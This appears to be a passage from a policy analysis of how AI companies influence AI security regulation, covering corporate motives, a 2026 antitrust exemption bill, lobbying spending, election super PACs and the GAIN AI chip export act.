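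In AI the worry is mostly about fixed costs, which are the same whatever the company's size. In 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed requiring a government licence for powerful models. GeekWire pointed out that this could insulate established companies from competition, since Microsoft already had nearly 350 employees working on the governance of new technologies and few others could match that. If a licence took a tenth as many people, about 35, at $200,000 each, every applicant would pay $7 million a year.

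| Company's annual revenue | Cost of the licence | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $7 million | 0.0035% |
| $2 billion | $7 million | 0.35% |
| $20 million | $7 million | 35% |

The smallest company probably closes or never starts. The largest profits only if it gains enough business to cover the $7 million the rule costs it. If ten companies with $20 million each in revenue close, and the largest picks up one fifth of their sales and keeps half of that as profit, it earns $20 million and comes out $13 million ahead. If only one of them closes, it earns $2 million and ends up $5 million behind. Both amounts are trivial to a company with $200 billion in revenue. A large company with this motive is more likely thinking of the one startup in ten that might have become a serious competitor.

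The motive to burden competitors is weaker if the rule exempts small firms. The Illinois law on protecting model weights applies only to large frontier developers, so supporting it does little to shut out startups. The motive is also weak among frontier developers, because all of them can afford $7 million. It can be very strong against open-weight developers of any size, who publish their model weights for anyone to download. A duty to keep weights secret would force them to give up their way of distributing models, while a closed developer would face only some expense and inconvenience.

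### Bootleggers and Baptists

Companies that gain from a rule rarely have to argue for it alone. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The two groups did not need to cooperate. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state in public, while the bootleggers' profits gave them a lasting interest in keeping the law.

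The two groups can agree on a rule's aim while only the bootleggers pay attention to its form. Congress's 1977 changes to the Clean Air Act led new coal power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal from western states. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air. Eastern coal producers, whose coal was high in sulphur, wanted to stop power companies from switching to western coal. A plain limit on emissions could have cleaned the air more cheaply, but it would not have protected the eastern mines.

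In Yandle's account, a rule that bootleggers support can still be a good one. The Sunday closing laws may really have reduced drinking on Sundays. But the account gives advocates of AI security a reason to check whether a company's preferred wording improves security in any way that simpler wording would not.

### Government help, reputation and real concern

Some proposals offer companies help as well as imposing duties on them. Developers can't buy a spy agency's knowledge of foreign hackers, which RAND expected them to need to reach the highest security level. A developer will probably accept some reporting and inspection in return if the help is worth more than the burden and the developer has something worth stealing. Closed developers easily meet the second condition because of distillation. A sponsor of the bill to help companies resist distillation told Johnson that staying ahead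 is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards theft over innovation.

Reputation is an easier motive to satisfy. GeekWire reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, won praise for his proactive approach at a Senate hearing on AI regulation in May 2023. A company earns such praise by endorsing an aim, before a specific text imposes burdens on it, so reputation probably explains general statements better than support for particular bills. Reputation can motivate support for a strict rule when customers, such as banks, care about a supplier's security but can't observe it, because a careful supplier gains if the law requires an outside audit that a careless one would fail.

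Some executives surely also believe that the risk is serious. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an intentional slowdown of AI development and warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported the call along with a hostile response from the FTC's chairman. Outsiders can't easily confirm that such concern is sincere, because a slowdown would also suit a company that is ahead, and a promise to pause if others do commits the company to nothing until they agree. A company's conduct is better evidence. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model to only a limited set of trusted partners, which presumably reduced its sales, but a limited release also makes distillation harder, so even this fits a commercial motive. The clearest sign of sincere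 concern would be a company that kept supporting a rule after its competitors had won an exemption from it.

### How interests differ between companies

A company's motives depend largely on its line of business. The table shows the usual pattern, inferred from who would pay for each kind of rule.

| Type of company | Has most reason to support | Has most reason to resist | Likeliest motives for support |
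|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Standards for protecting weights that rivals must also meet; federal help against theft and distillation | Release delays that rivals escape; emergency shutdown powers | Common floor; government help |
| Large cloud providers | Customer checks that every provider must run | Checks that send foreign customers to foreign providers | Legal certainty; higher costs for rivals |
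| Small cloud providers | Checks with a size threshold, or ones that a shared service can run for them | Fixed duties designed around the largest providers | Avoiding a stricter rule |
| Chip makers | Action against smugglers; export limits that foreign competitors must also follow | Unilateral export bans; duties to track chips after sale | Legal certainty; common floor |
| Open-weight developers | Voluntary security guidance; tests they can finish before publication | Licensing; any duty to keep weights secret or recall a model | Reputation; avoiding a stricter rule |

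Chip makers are the most consistent opponents, since export controls directly reduce their sales. The Semiconductor Industry Association urged leaders of both chambers to remove Republican senator Jim Banks's chip export language from a defence bill that the Senate was debating, according to Punchbowl News' *Chip industry fights ‘America First’ export control proposal*. Individual companies can depart from the pattern. Microsoft, a large cloud provider, has proposed duties for operators of AI infrastructure, while Google has warned of burdens on cloud providers.

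### The 2026 attempt at an antitrust exemption

Companies could also agree on a common floor themselves, if antitrust law allowed it. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement to hold back new models could look like a limit on output, which courts often treat the same way as price-fixing.

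Just Security's article argues that this fear already blocks useful cooperation. In-house lawyers can't quickly approve a researcher's call to a competitor. Meserole testified that the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Each company sees only some of the suspicious accounts, so none sees the whole campaign. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in late 2024, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained that they had offered no replacement. The article comes from people at the Law Reform Institute, which has a stake in the matter because it advised the sponsors of a bill to fix the problem.

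Sponsors first tried to pass the bill as an amendment to other legislation. Representative Bob Latta, a Republican, filed one version, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026), on 18 June. The Congressional Record for 13 July contains a similar amendment to the Senate's defence bill from Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff. Ten days later, sponsors in both chambers introduced a standalone bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year.

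The standalone bill would protect two kinds of conduct. Companies could share information and help each other with listed risks, including theft and distillation by hostile states, AI-assisted weapons, and models that escape control. They could also agree to delay or limit AI development or release to reduce those risks, if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. The department could still obtain an injunction if the company failed to prove this, or if the department showed that the agreement would probably increase the risks overall.

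These limits are weaker for agreements on delays than for sharing information. The clause stating that the bill does not permit price-fixing, market allocation or boycotts covers only the exchange of information and help. An agreement on prices would fail the purpose test anyway, but an agreement on who may release what, and when, could look much like dividing up a market. Companies would only have to give notice, not wait for approval, and the public could not obtain the notices.

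The text also changed between June and July. Latta's amendment gave the FTC notice of planned delays and the power to seek injunctions, and it removed the exemption if either agency determined that companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. The July Senate bill drops the FTC's role and these grounds for removing the exemption. In the list of risks, it adds distillation to the item on theft by hostile states and moves that item from fifth to first.

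A wide coalition endorsed the July bill. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, quotes Google, software trade groups, a health-sector security network, the conservative Heritage Foundation, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Google wanted clear rules for sharing threat information, Heritage wanted to stop the Chinese Communist Party, and the advocacy group Encode AI wanted to remove companies' excuse for silence. The coalition resembles Yandle's, but Google made its case openly, and the bill relieves companies of a legal risk, whereas the rules in Yandle's examples restricted their competitors. Such varied support should help the bill, given Lorenz's findings on committee action. But the announcement describes the bill as a way to share information and coordinate defences, and never mentions agreements to delay models.

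In September, Amodei asked that rival companies be allowed to coordinate a slower pace of development. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replied without naming Anthropic that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because together they would protect incumbents from challengers. He said this was his personal opinion and that President Trump would set the policy. By October the administration was describing the companies' request as an attempt to dig a moat, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. Yet in April the same administration had promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. The slowdown request probably made the narrower proposal on distillation harder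 to pass.

Antitrust specialists are also doubtful. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of experts whether safety cooperation needs special protection. Most rejected an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Court rejected that defence. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves companies more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

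Just Security's article answers that guidance would not stop private plaintiffs or state-law claims, and that formal agency opinions often take months. The argument is persuasive for sharing information about attacks, where speed matters and the danger to competition is small. It is less persuasive for delays, because Congress could require a delay directly, and companies that obeyed would not need an agreement among themselves. The main argument for letting companies agree on delays is that Congress may act too late.

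### Whether motive matters

A company's motive for supporting a rule helps predict how long its support will last. A developer that backs a mild rule to avoid a strict one will lose interest when the strict one fails. A developer that wants a common minimum standard is likely to stay supportive while the rule binds its competitors, and may even help enforce it. One that hopes to burden small rivals will resist any amendment that exempts them. Positions can change a lot in a short time, as when OpenAI went from Altman's call for a new federal agency in 2023 to proposing a voluntary partnership in 2025, and officials who had planned around the first position would have needed a new plan.

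A company's reasons for supporting a rule have no legal force, because courts and agencies enforce the text. If a rule requires developers to isolate their model weights, a thief faces the same obstacles whether the developers supported it out of fear, ambition or conscience. Motives are also mixed, and outsiders mostly have to guess at them. A legislator who rejected every proposal with a self-interested supporter would discard some good ones and have very few left.

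Both arguments are right, but they apply to different decisions. Whether a rule is worth having should be judged by its text, while a company's likely motive should inform how far to rely on the company before the vote and during the rulemaking that follows. A suspected motive is also a reason to read particular clauses more closely. For example, anyone who fears that developers would use an antitrust exemption to protect their lead can check who has the power to stop an agreement. The FTC had an explicit role in June and none in July.

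## The channels through which AI companies influence policy

A company's support or opposition changes a proposal's chances only if it reaches the people who decide. Companies can reach them through at least nine channels. Some leave public records every quarter, while others leave almost none.

| Channel | Who acts | On whom | At what stage | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct lobbying | Staff lobbyists, hired firms, executives | Legislators, agencies, the White House | Every stage | Spending, bills and bodies contacted, but not positions |
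| Written comments | Companies and their associations | Agencies and White House offices | Before a plan, or after a draft rule | The text of most comments |
| Testimony and draft text | Executives, engineers, lawyers | Committees and their staff | Drafting, hearings, amendments | Testimony, but rarely suggested wording |
| Trade associations | Associations that companies pay for | Legislators and agencies | Every stage | Letters and spending, but rarely which member wanted what |
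| Campaign money | Companies, executives, investors | Candidates and, indirectly, sitting legislators | Elections | Donors to political committees, but not to many nonprofits |
| Movement of staff | Former officials and former company staff | Old and new colleagues | Drafting, rulemaking, enforcement | Job histories and ethics filings |
| Technical standards | Company engineers | Committees that write standards | Before a rule, or after a law that relies on a standard | Published drafts and some member lists |
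| Research funding | Companies and their foundations | Universities and think tanks | Often years before a proposal | Funding that researchers declare |
| Public opinion | Companies, publicity firms, nonprofits | Voters and journalists | Before and during a debate | Advertisements, but not always who paid |

Companies often send the same message through several channels. A company might pay for a study, cite it in a written comment and have an association repeat its findings to a committee, which may then think it has heard from three independent sources.

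### Which channels observers notice

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture in AI, meaning policy steered towards an industry's interest and away from the public's. Fifteen named agenda-setting, which is influence over the problems officials discuss and the solutions they consider. Thirteen named advocacy, which includes lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of the information that reaches officials. Seven mentioned officials' deference to prestigious companies, and seven mentioned the shaping of news coverage.

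Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Many involved companies framing the public argument, for example by claiming that regulation stifles innovation.

Neither study can show how much any channel changes policy. The interviews measure how many experts thought of a channel, but a channel named by 15 experts could still have little effect. The news articles over-represent conflicts that reporters noticed. For example, the press would probably not cover ten engineers at a standards meeting agreeing on a weaker definition of theft. Neither study compares policies that companies tried to influence with similar ones they left alone, and a failed attempt can count the same as a successful one.

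The two studies are more useful as checklists. Wei and colleagues' results are also a reason for caution about lobbying statistics, because their experts most often named agenda-setting, which no law requires companies to disclose.

### Direct lobbying

American law requires an organisation that employs lobbyists to report every quarter roughly what it spent on lobbying, which issues and bills it lobbied on, who did the lobbying, and which chambers or agencies they contacted. The organisation does not have to report which officials they met, what position they took, or how the money was divided between issues. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for that employer over three months, so a chief executive who occasionally visits the president usually isn't named in the reports. Public testimony and formal written comments don't count as lobbying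 contacts.

The latest company-by-company figures cover April to June 2026. Most come from *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026), and Amazon's comes from Quartz (2026).

| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Amazon | $4.36 million |
| Oracle | $2.00 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
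| OpenAI | $1.20 million |
| Google, Microsoft, Apple and Tesla combined | $9.65 million |

Frontier developers still spend less than the largest technology companies, but they are catching up. Anthropic's spending more than doubled in a year and OpenAI's nearly doubled, while the total for the largest technology companies barely changed from the previous quarter. Amazon still spent more than Anthropic and OpenAI combined.

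The developers' lobbying spending rose again in the third quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, puts the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter. Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

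POGO's total implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the figures in the table add up to only $4.42 million, so the two counts can't be combined. The gap may exist because outside lobbying firms file their own reports. A company's report should already include what it pays those firms, so adding their reports to the company's counts some money twice.

None of these figures shows what companies spend on AI security. Meta also lobbies on children's online safety and many other subjects, and it reports one total for everything. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reported that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, but any such total is approximate because a firm that lobbied on AI and four other issues reports a single fee.

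The reports are better evidence of what a company cares about. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) found that in the second quarter Anthropic lobbied mainly on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and contacted both chambers of Congress, the White House and the Commerce Department. Some of the lobbying was presumably about the department's June licence requirement for two Anthropic models, but the filing can't show how much. Nvidia's reports name particular chip bills, and *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026) used the reports to check a news story about the company's spending.

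Companies also share lobbyists. Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform, counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress. Thirty of them worked for outside lobbying firms that represented at least two of the six companies. These companies often disagree, so a legislator may hear opposite requests from the same lobbying firm.

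Some efforts to gain access do not appear in lobbying totals. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that several companies pledged money for President Trump's new White House ballroom, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's political committee. The president issues executive orders, so companies have a reason to seek his goodwill. It is hard to establish whether the gifts changed any AI policy, because the same companies also had lobbyists, allies in the administration and an argument about competition with China that the president already accepted.

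### Testimony, draft text and trade associations

Congressional committees usually publish testimony, so anyone can check what an executive told them. But help with drafting, which Hall and Deardorff regard as central to lobbying, is among the hardest kinds of influence to observe because companies normally send suggested wording to staff in private.

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) gives a rare look at private lobbying, based on documents that the European Commission released on request. In 2022 OpenAI argued to European officials that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as "high-risk", a category that carries heavy duties. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not put them in that category. By then OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for AI regulation. A company can want regulation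 and still object to a particular category, but someone who read only OpenAI's public statements would have missed its objection to this one. Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments in Brussels, so the outcome can't be credited to OpenAI alone.

A trade association lets a company oppose a popular measure without putting its name to the opposition. For example, the Semiconductor Industry Association asked for Senator Banks's chip export language to be removed from a defence bill, and no single chip maker had to take the blame. Associations file lobbying reports too, and Issue One's *Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence Operations* (2026) included them when it put first-quarter lobbying by 11 technology companies at $20 million. But associations don't have to reveal which members asked for a position or which objected. They also tend to avoid positions that would drive out a large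 member, so a developer can endorse a security rule while its own association lobbies against it.

### Comments on the 2025 AI Action Plan

Written comments are the easiest channel to study, because the government usually publishes them in full. In February 2025 the White House asked the public what a national plan for AI should contain, and it received more than 10,000 replies. The plan it published that July, *America's AI Action Plan*, contains recognisable counterparts to several of the companies' requests on security.

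| What the company asked for | What the plan contains |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: keep federal testing of models for national security risks, with authority in statute | CAISI is to evaluate frontier models for such risks, but the plan does not ask Congress for a statute |
| Anthropic: exchange threat information with intelligence agencies and set security standards for data centres | Defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies are to help developers protect their work; new standards for high-security data centres |
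| Anthropic: tighter chip export controls, including on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market | Better enforcement, possible checks on chips' location and new controls on parts for chip-making equipment, but no limit on the H20 |
| OpenAI: a voluntary partnership with government, with relief from state AI laws in return | Government evaluation in partnership with developers; agencies may consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds, but the plan does not override those rules |
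| Google: export rules that put less burden on American cloud providers | Support for selling American chips, models and cloud services together to allies |

Anthropic's requests on security match the plan fairly well. The clearest exception is the H20 chip. About a week before the plan appeared, Nvidia announced that the government would let it resume selling the H20 to China. Anthropic described the overlap between its comments and the plan as a sign of shared understanding.

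That description may be accurate, so a match doesn't prove influence. The government had set up a body in 2023 to test AI models, so officials didn't need Anthropic to suggest the idea. Others had also made the same proposals. RAND's 2024 report called for help from the national security agencies, and several think tanks had suggested checking where chips end up. The government received more than 10,000 comments, so almost anything in the plan would match somebody's request.

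Companies also tend to request what they expect officials to like, just as they tend to endorse bills that are likely to pass, so officials may adopt most of a company's requests even if the company had no influence. A company may also have had influence that the plan doesn't show, for example by privately talking officials out of a strict rule.

Published drafts allow a stronger test than matching a wish list to a finished plan, because researchers can compare the text before and after the comments. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) made this comparison for about 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that final rules moved in the direction business commenters wanted, and that other commenters had no comparable influence. Businesses also had more influence when they sent a larger share of the comments. Agencies may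 still have made some of the changes for their own reasons. The results seem to conflict with Dwidar's later finding that agencies do not favour coalitions dominated by business, but both can be right, because Dwidar looked only at comments that organisations signed jointly.

The White House published no draft of the Action Plan, so nobody can run this test on it. The proposed customer identification rule for cloud providers did have a public draft, so it is a better case for studying the effect of comments.

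Companies can also influence an agency through the sheer length of their technical comments. Legal scholar Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) argues that agencies have to consider everything they receive, while commenters have little reason to be brief. An agency with three engineers may spend months answering one company's objections, and groups with less money may be unable to follow the argument. Because companies hold much of the relevant knowledge about AI security, it will be hard to tell when detail helps an agency and when it mainly exhausts its staff.

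### Staff, standards and research

AI companies may not need to submit comments on a plan if people from their industry are writing it. Two of the three officials who presented the Action Plan came from the technology business. Michael Kratsios had been an executive at Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, and David Sacks was a venture capitalist. Their presence could explain the plan's friendliness to industry as well as companies' comments could. But Trump also chose them because he already wanted such a plan, so their appointments may be as much an effect of the policy as a cause.

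People also move from government to AI companies. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the federal AI Safety Institute, went to Anthropic in 2025. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that some companies have hired people with close ties to the Trump administration. Federal law bars many senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year after they leave, but they can still advise colleagues who lobby it.

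Clients seem to pay for connections. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that when a senator left office, lobbyists who had once worked for that senator lost 24% of their revenue on average. The senator's departure didn't change what the lobbyists knew about policy, so the lost income probably reflects lost access. The study doesn't show that this access changed any law.

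The movement of staff between AI companies and government benefits AI security. An agency that has to judge whether a data centre could resist a foreign intelligence service needs people who have protected data centres, and most of those people have worked in industry or for the military. An agency that refused to hire anyone from industry would depend even more on companies' written advice. The risk of a conflict of interest is greatest when an official expects to return to the companies they regulate. Outsiders can see job histories and some financial disclosures, but not whether an official is hoping for a job offer.

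Technical standards give companies influence over details that legislators leave open. A law might require "appropriate" protection of model weights, and a standard would then define what is appropriate. In the European Union, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the AI Act. The European committee that drafts these standards consists largely of volunteers. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group critical of business lobbying, reported in 2025 that over half the members it identified came from companies or consultancies. Unlike large firms, universities and small charities often can't spare an engineer for years of meetings.

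In the United States, NIST invites companies to workshops and publishes drafts, so outsiders can see more of the process. The draft standard for SL5, the top security level, also drew on advice from security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Such staff know which measures would break a training run and which their employers would find expensive, but a published draft doesn't show which of these concerns led to a change.

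Companies can influence research years before anyone writes a bill. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several philanthropists, announced a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety research. Researchers also often need access to unreleased models or interviews with security staff, as RAND did for its 2024 report, and only companies can grant these. A company can benefit by choosing which topics to fund. If it funds ten studies of foreign hackers and none of its own employees' access to model weights, the published evidence will make hackers look like the main problem, even if every study is sound. Funding declarations show who paid for a finished study but not which proposals a company turned down.

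### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies cannot give money directly to candidates for Congress. They and their executives can, however, give unlimited sums to super PACs, political committees that may advertise for or against candidates but not coordinate with them. AI companies and investors first used super PACs on a large scale in the 2026 elections, funding super PACs on both sides of the debate over AI regulation.

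Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a national AI law that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network started in August 2025 with around $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and the Brockmans were also among its biggest donors. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that the group not spend the money on elections.

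Meta set up its own committees and focused particularly on states considering AI laws or limits on data centres. *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that Meta put in $65 million but later took back $25 million. A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and did not explain them.

| Network | Money raised | Notable spending | Result |
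|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | About $100 million at launch; just over $20 million left after the election | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores in a New York primary | Bores lost |
| Leading the Future | As above | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina | Graham lost |
| Public First | Includes $1 million from Amodei | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
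| Meta's committees | $65 million, less $25 million refunded | About $1.2 million for Xavier Becerra, Democratic nominee for governor of California | Not comparable: Becerra won the primary before facing the general election |

Published totals for the whole industry vary because they measure different things. Quartz reported in July that the industry had committed at least $265 million through super PACs, a figure that predates Meta's refunds. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in gifts from AI developers and prominent individuals to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. Stan's figure of $79 million covers only what AI super PACs had spent on House and Senate races. Of the three, the $79 million is the best guide to how much voters saw, and the $265 million is closer to what a nervous legislator might have feared in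 July.

The New York primary drew more of this money than any other race. Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's law on frontier AI models. Leading the Future spent money attacking him, and Public First spent nearly twice as much defending him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target but didn't get an opponent of regulation in his place. An advocate for AI regulation told POGO in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but Public First's spending on this race shows this was an exaggeration.

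The networks became cautious after that primary. They had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, reports that the network had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. If it did, the public record shows the network's spending but may not show who finally received the money.

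Spending on safe seats makes a super PAC look more powerful than it is. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that the AI groups copied. Fairshake's side boasted that it had backed the winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only ten of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million was spent backing candidates who lost. The AI networks also did poorly in close races. Stan, citing a tally by *Fortune*, reports that most of the Republicans they supported in such races lost, regardless of which network backed them.

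Election results can't show whether the money influenced policy. A super PAC that spends $8 million against one legislator, about four times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in a quarter, can lose the race and still frighten others. The effect would then be bills that legislators never introduced, which are nearly impossible to count. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency networks' leverage came from a reputation for dominance, which their losses have weakened. The same should be true of the AI networks, although a legislator in a close primary may still prefer not to risk provoking them.

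### Public opinion

Companies try to shape what voters think as well as whom they elect. In November 2025, an arm of Leading the Future announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single national AI law. Most voters had more immediate concerns, such as data centres near their homes. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. Stan reports that on election day, voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

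Some candidates attacked their opponents for having the industry's support. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, found 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements on holding the industry to account. The group had found only two advertisements mentioning the big technology companies between 2020 and 2024. One of the new advertisements attacked Laurie Buckhout, a candidate in North Carolina, for having the support of an AI super PAC. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline".

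This hostility complicates the use of industry support for AI security. A public endorsement from an AI company can still persuade a committee that a rule is workable, but a legislator's opponent may now use it in an attack ad. Private assurance carries less of that risk but leaves voters with less to check. The problem is probably smaller for technical measures that few voters follow. It would be larger for a measure that also gave companies a visible benefit, such as protection from lawsuits or an exemption from state law.

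The election will also change whom companies need to persuade. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. They will therefore choose the committee chairs from January 2027, which matters more for a pending AI security bill than any single race the AI networks fought.

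## Chip export controls and a divided industry

Export controls on AI chips divide the industry because they reduce chip makers' sales but can leave more chips for American buyers. Congress considered such controls in its defence bills of 2025 and 2026. Negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act in 2025, even though some of the largest chip buyers supported it. In 2026 they kept three other measures that most of the industry opposed.

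### What the GAIN AI Act required

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act would have given American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones. Senator Jim Banks led the bill, which had sponsors from both parties. The Senate passed a version as part of its defence bill on 9 October 2025, and standalone bills followed in both chambers within about a month.

The act applied when a chip maker sought a licence to sell advanced AI chips in any of about two dozen "countries of concern", including China. As Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) explains, the seller had to certify that:

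1. it had announced the planned sale publicly and given American buyers the right to take the chips first;
2. it had no backlog of American requests for those chips;
3. it could not reasonably foresee that the sale would create a backlog within 12 months.

Suppose a Chinese company agreed to buy 10,000 chips for $200 million. The chip maker would have to announce the deal, and an American cloud provider could then buy the chips instead. If no American company wanted them, the chip maker could make its certification and apply for the licence, which the Commerce Department could still refuse.

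The act also exempted trusted cloud operators. An American company that met security and ownership conditions could send chips to its own data centres abroad without seeking a licence for each shipment. The security argument is that an American operator can watch chips in its own buildings. But the exemption also gave the largest cloud providers a commercial reason to support the act, because they run data centres in many countries.

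Banks revised the bill in October. He said the changes did not alter its intent but made it "stronger in a lot of ways", according to Bloomberg Government's *Senator Bucking Nvidia Opposition Tightens AI Chip Export Bill* (2025).

### Who supported it

The companies' positions mostly followed their place in the market. Reuters' *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China*, which relays a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, says that among the buyers, Microsoft supported the act publicly, officials at Amazon's cloud unit told Senate staff privately that they supported it, and Meta and Google took no position. Anthropic, which needs large numbers of chips and competes with Chinese developers, also supported it, and Nvidia opposed it.

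Senate staff could learn from Amazon's private assurance that a major buyer was on their side, but the sponsors couldn't easily use it to persuade anyone else. Amazon may have stayed quiet publicly because it depends on Nvidia for many of its chips.

Amazon and Microsoft stood to gain a lot from the act. The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* points out that it would have given them priority access to chips. They also had little to lose, because they mainly rent out the AI chips they design through their clouds, so a limit on selling chips to China would hurt them far less than Nvidia. Their support was weak evidence of whether chip makers could comply, but it showed that the act had backing in American business, which might reassure a senator worried about looking hostile to technology companies.

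### The arguments about priority

Supporters argued that American companies were short of chips and should not have to wait behind Chinese ones. One of them called the act "a measured, technical, and time-sensitive solution" in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025). The act also had a security rationale, since a chip that goes to an American data centre cannot train a model for the Chinese military. It would have redirected chips without banning any sale outright.

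Opponents replied that there was no chip shortage to fix. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, a commentary by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell for the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Nvidia's statement that it never deprives American customers to serve the rest of the world. It also quotes White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, who said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. Howell considered the act protectionist because it covered even chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls.

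The buyers' own statements gave opponents of the act some support. In October 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors the bottleneck might be electrical power. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said her company had been short of space or power rather than chips. Although Amazon and Microsoft are among its donors, Brookings cites both remarks as evidence against the act.

The claim that chips were plentiful also weakens part of the case against the act. If Nvidia had enough chips for everyone, it could truthfully certify that it had no backlog, and few American buyers would take over a Chinese order. Nvidia would then have lost few sales under the act. If chips were scarce, it would have lost more, but American buyers would have needed the priority.

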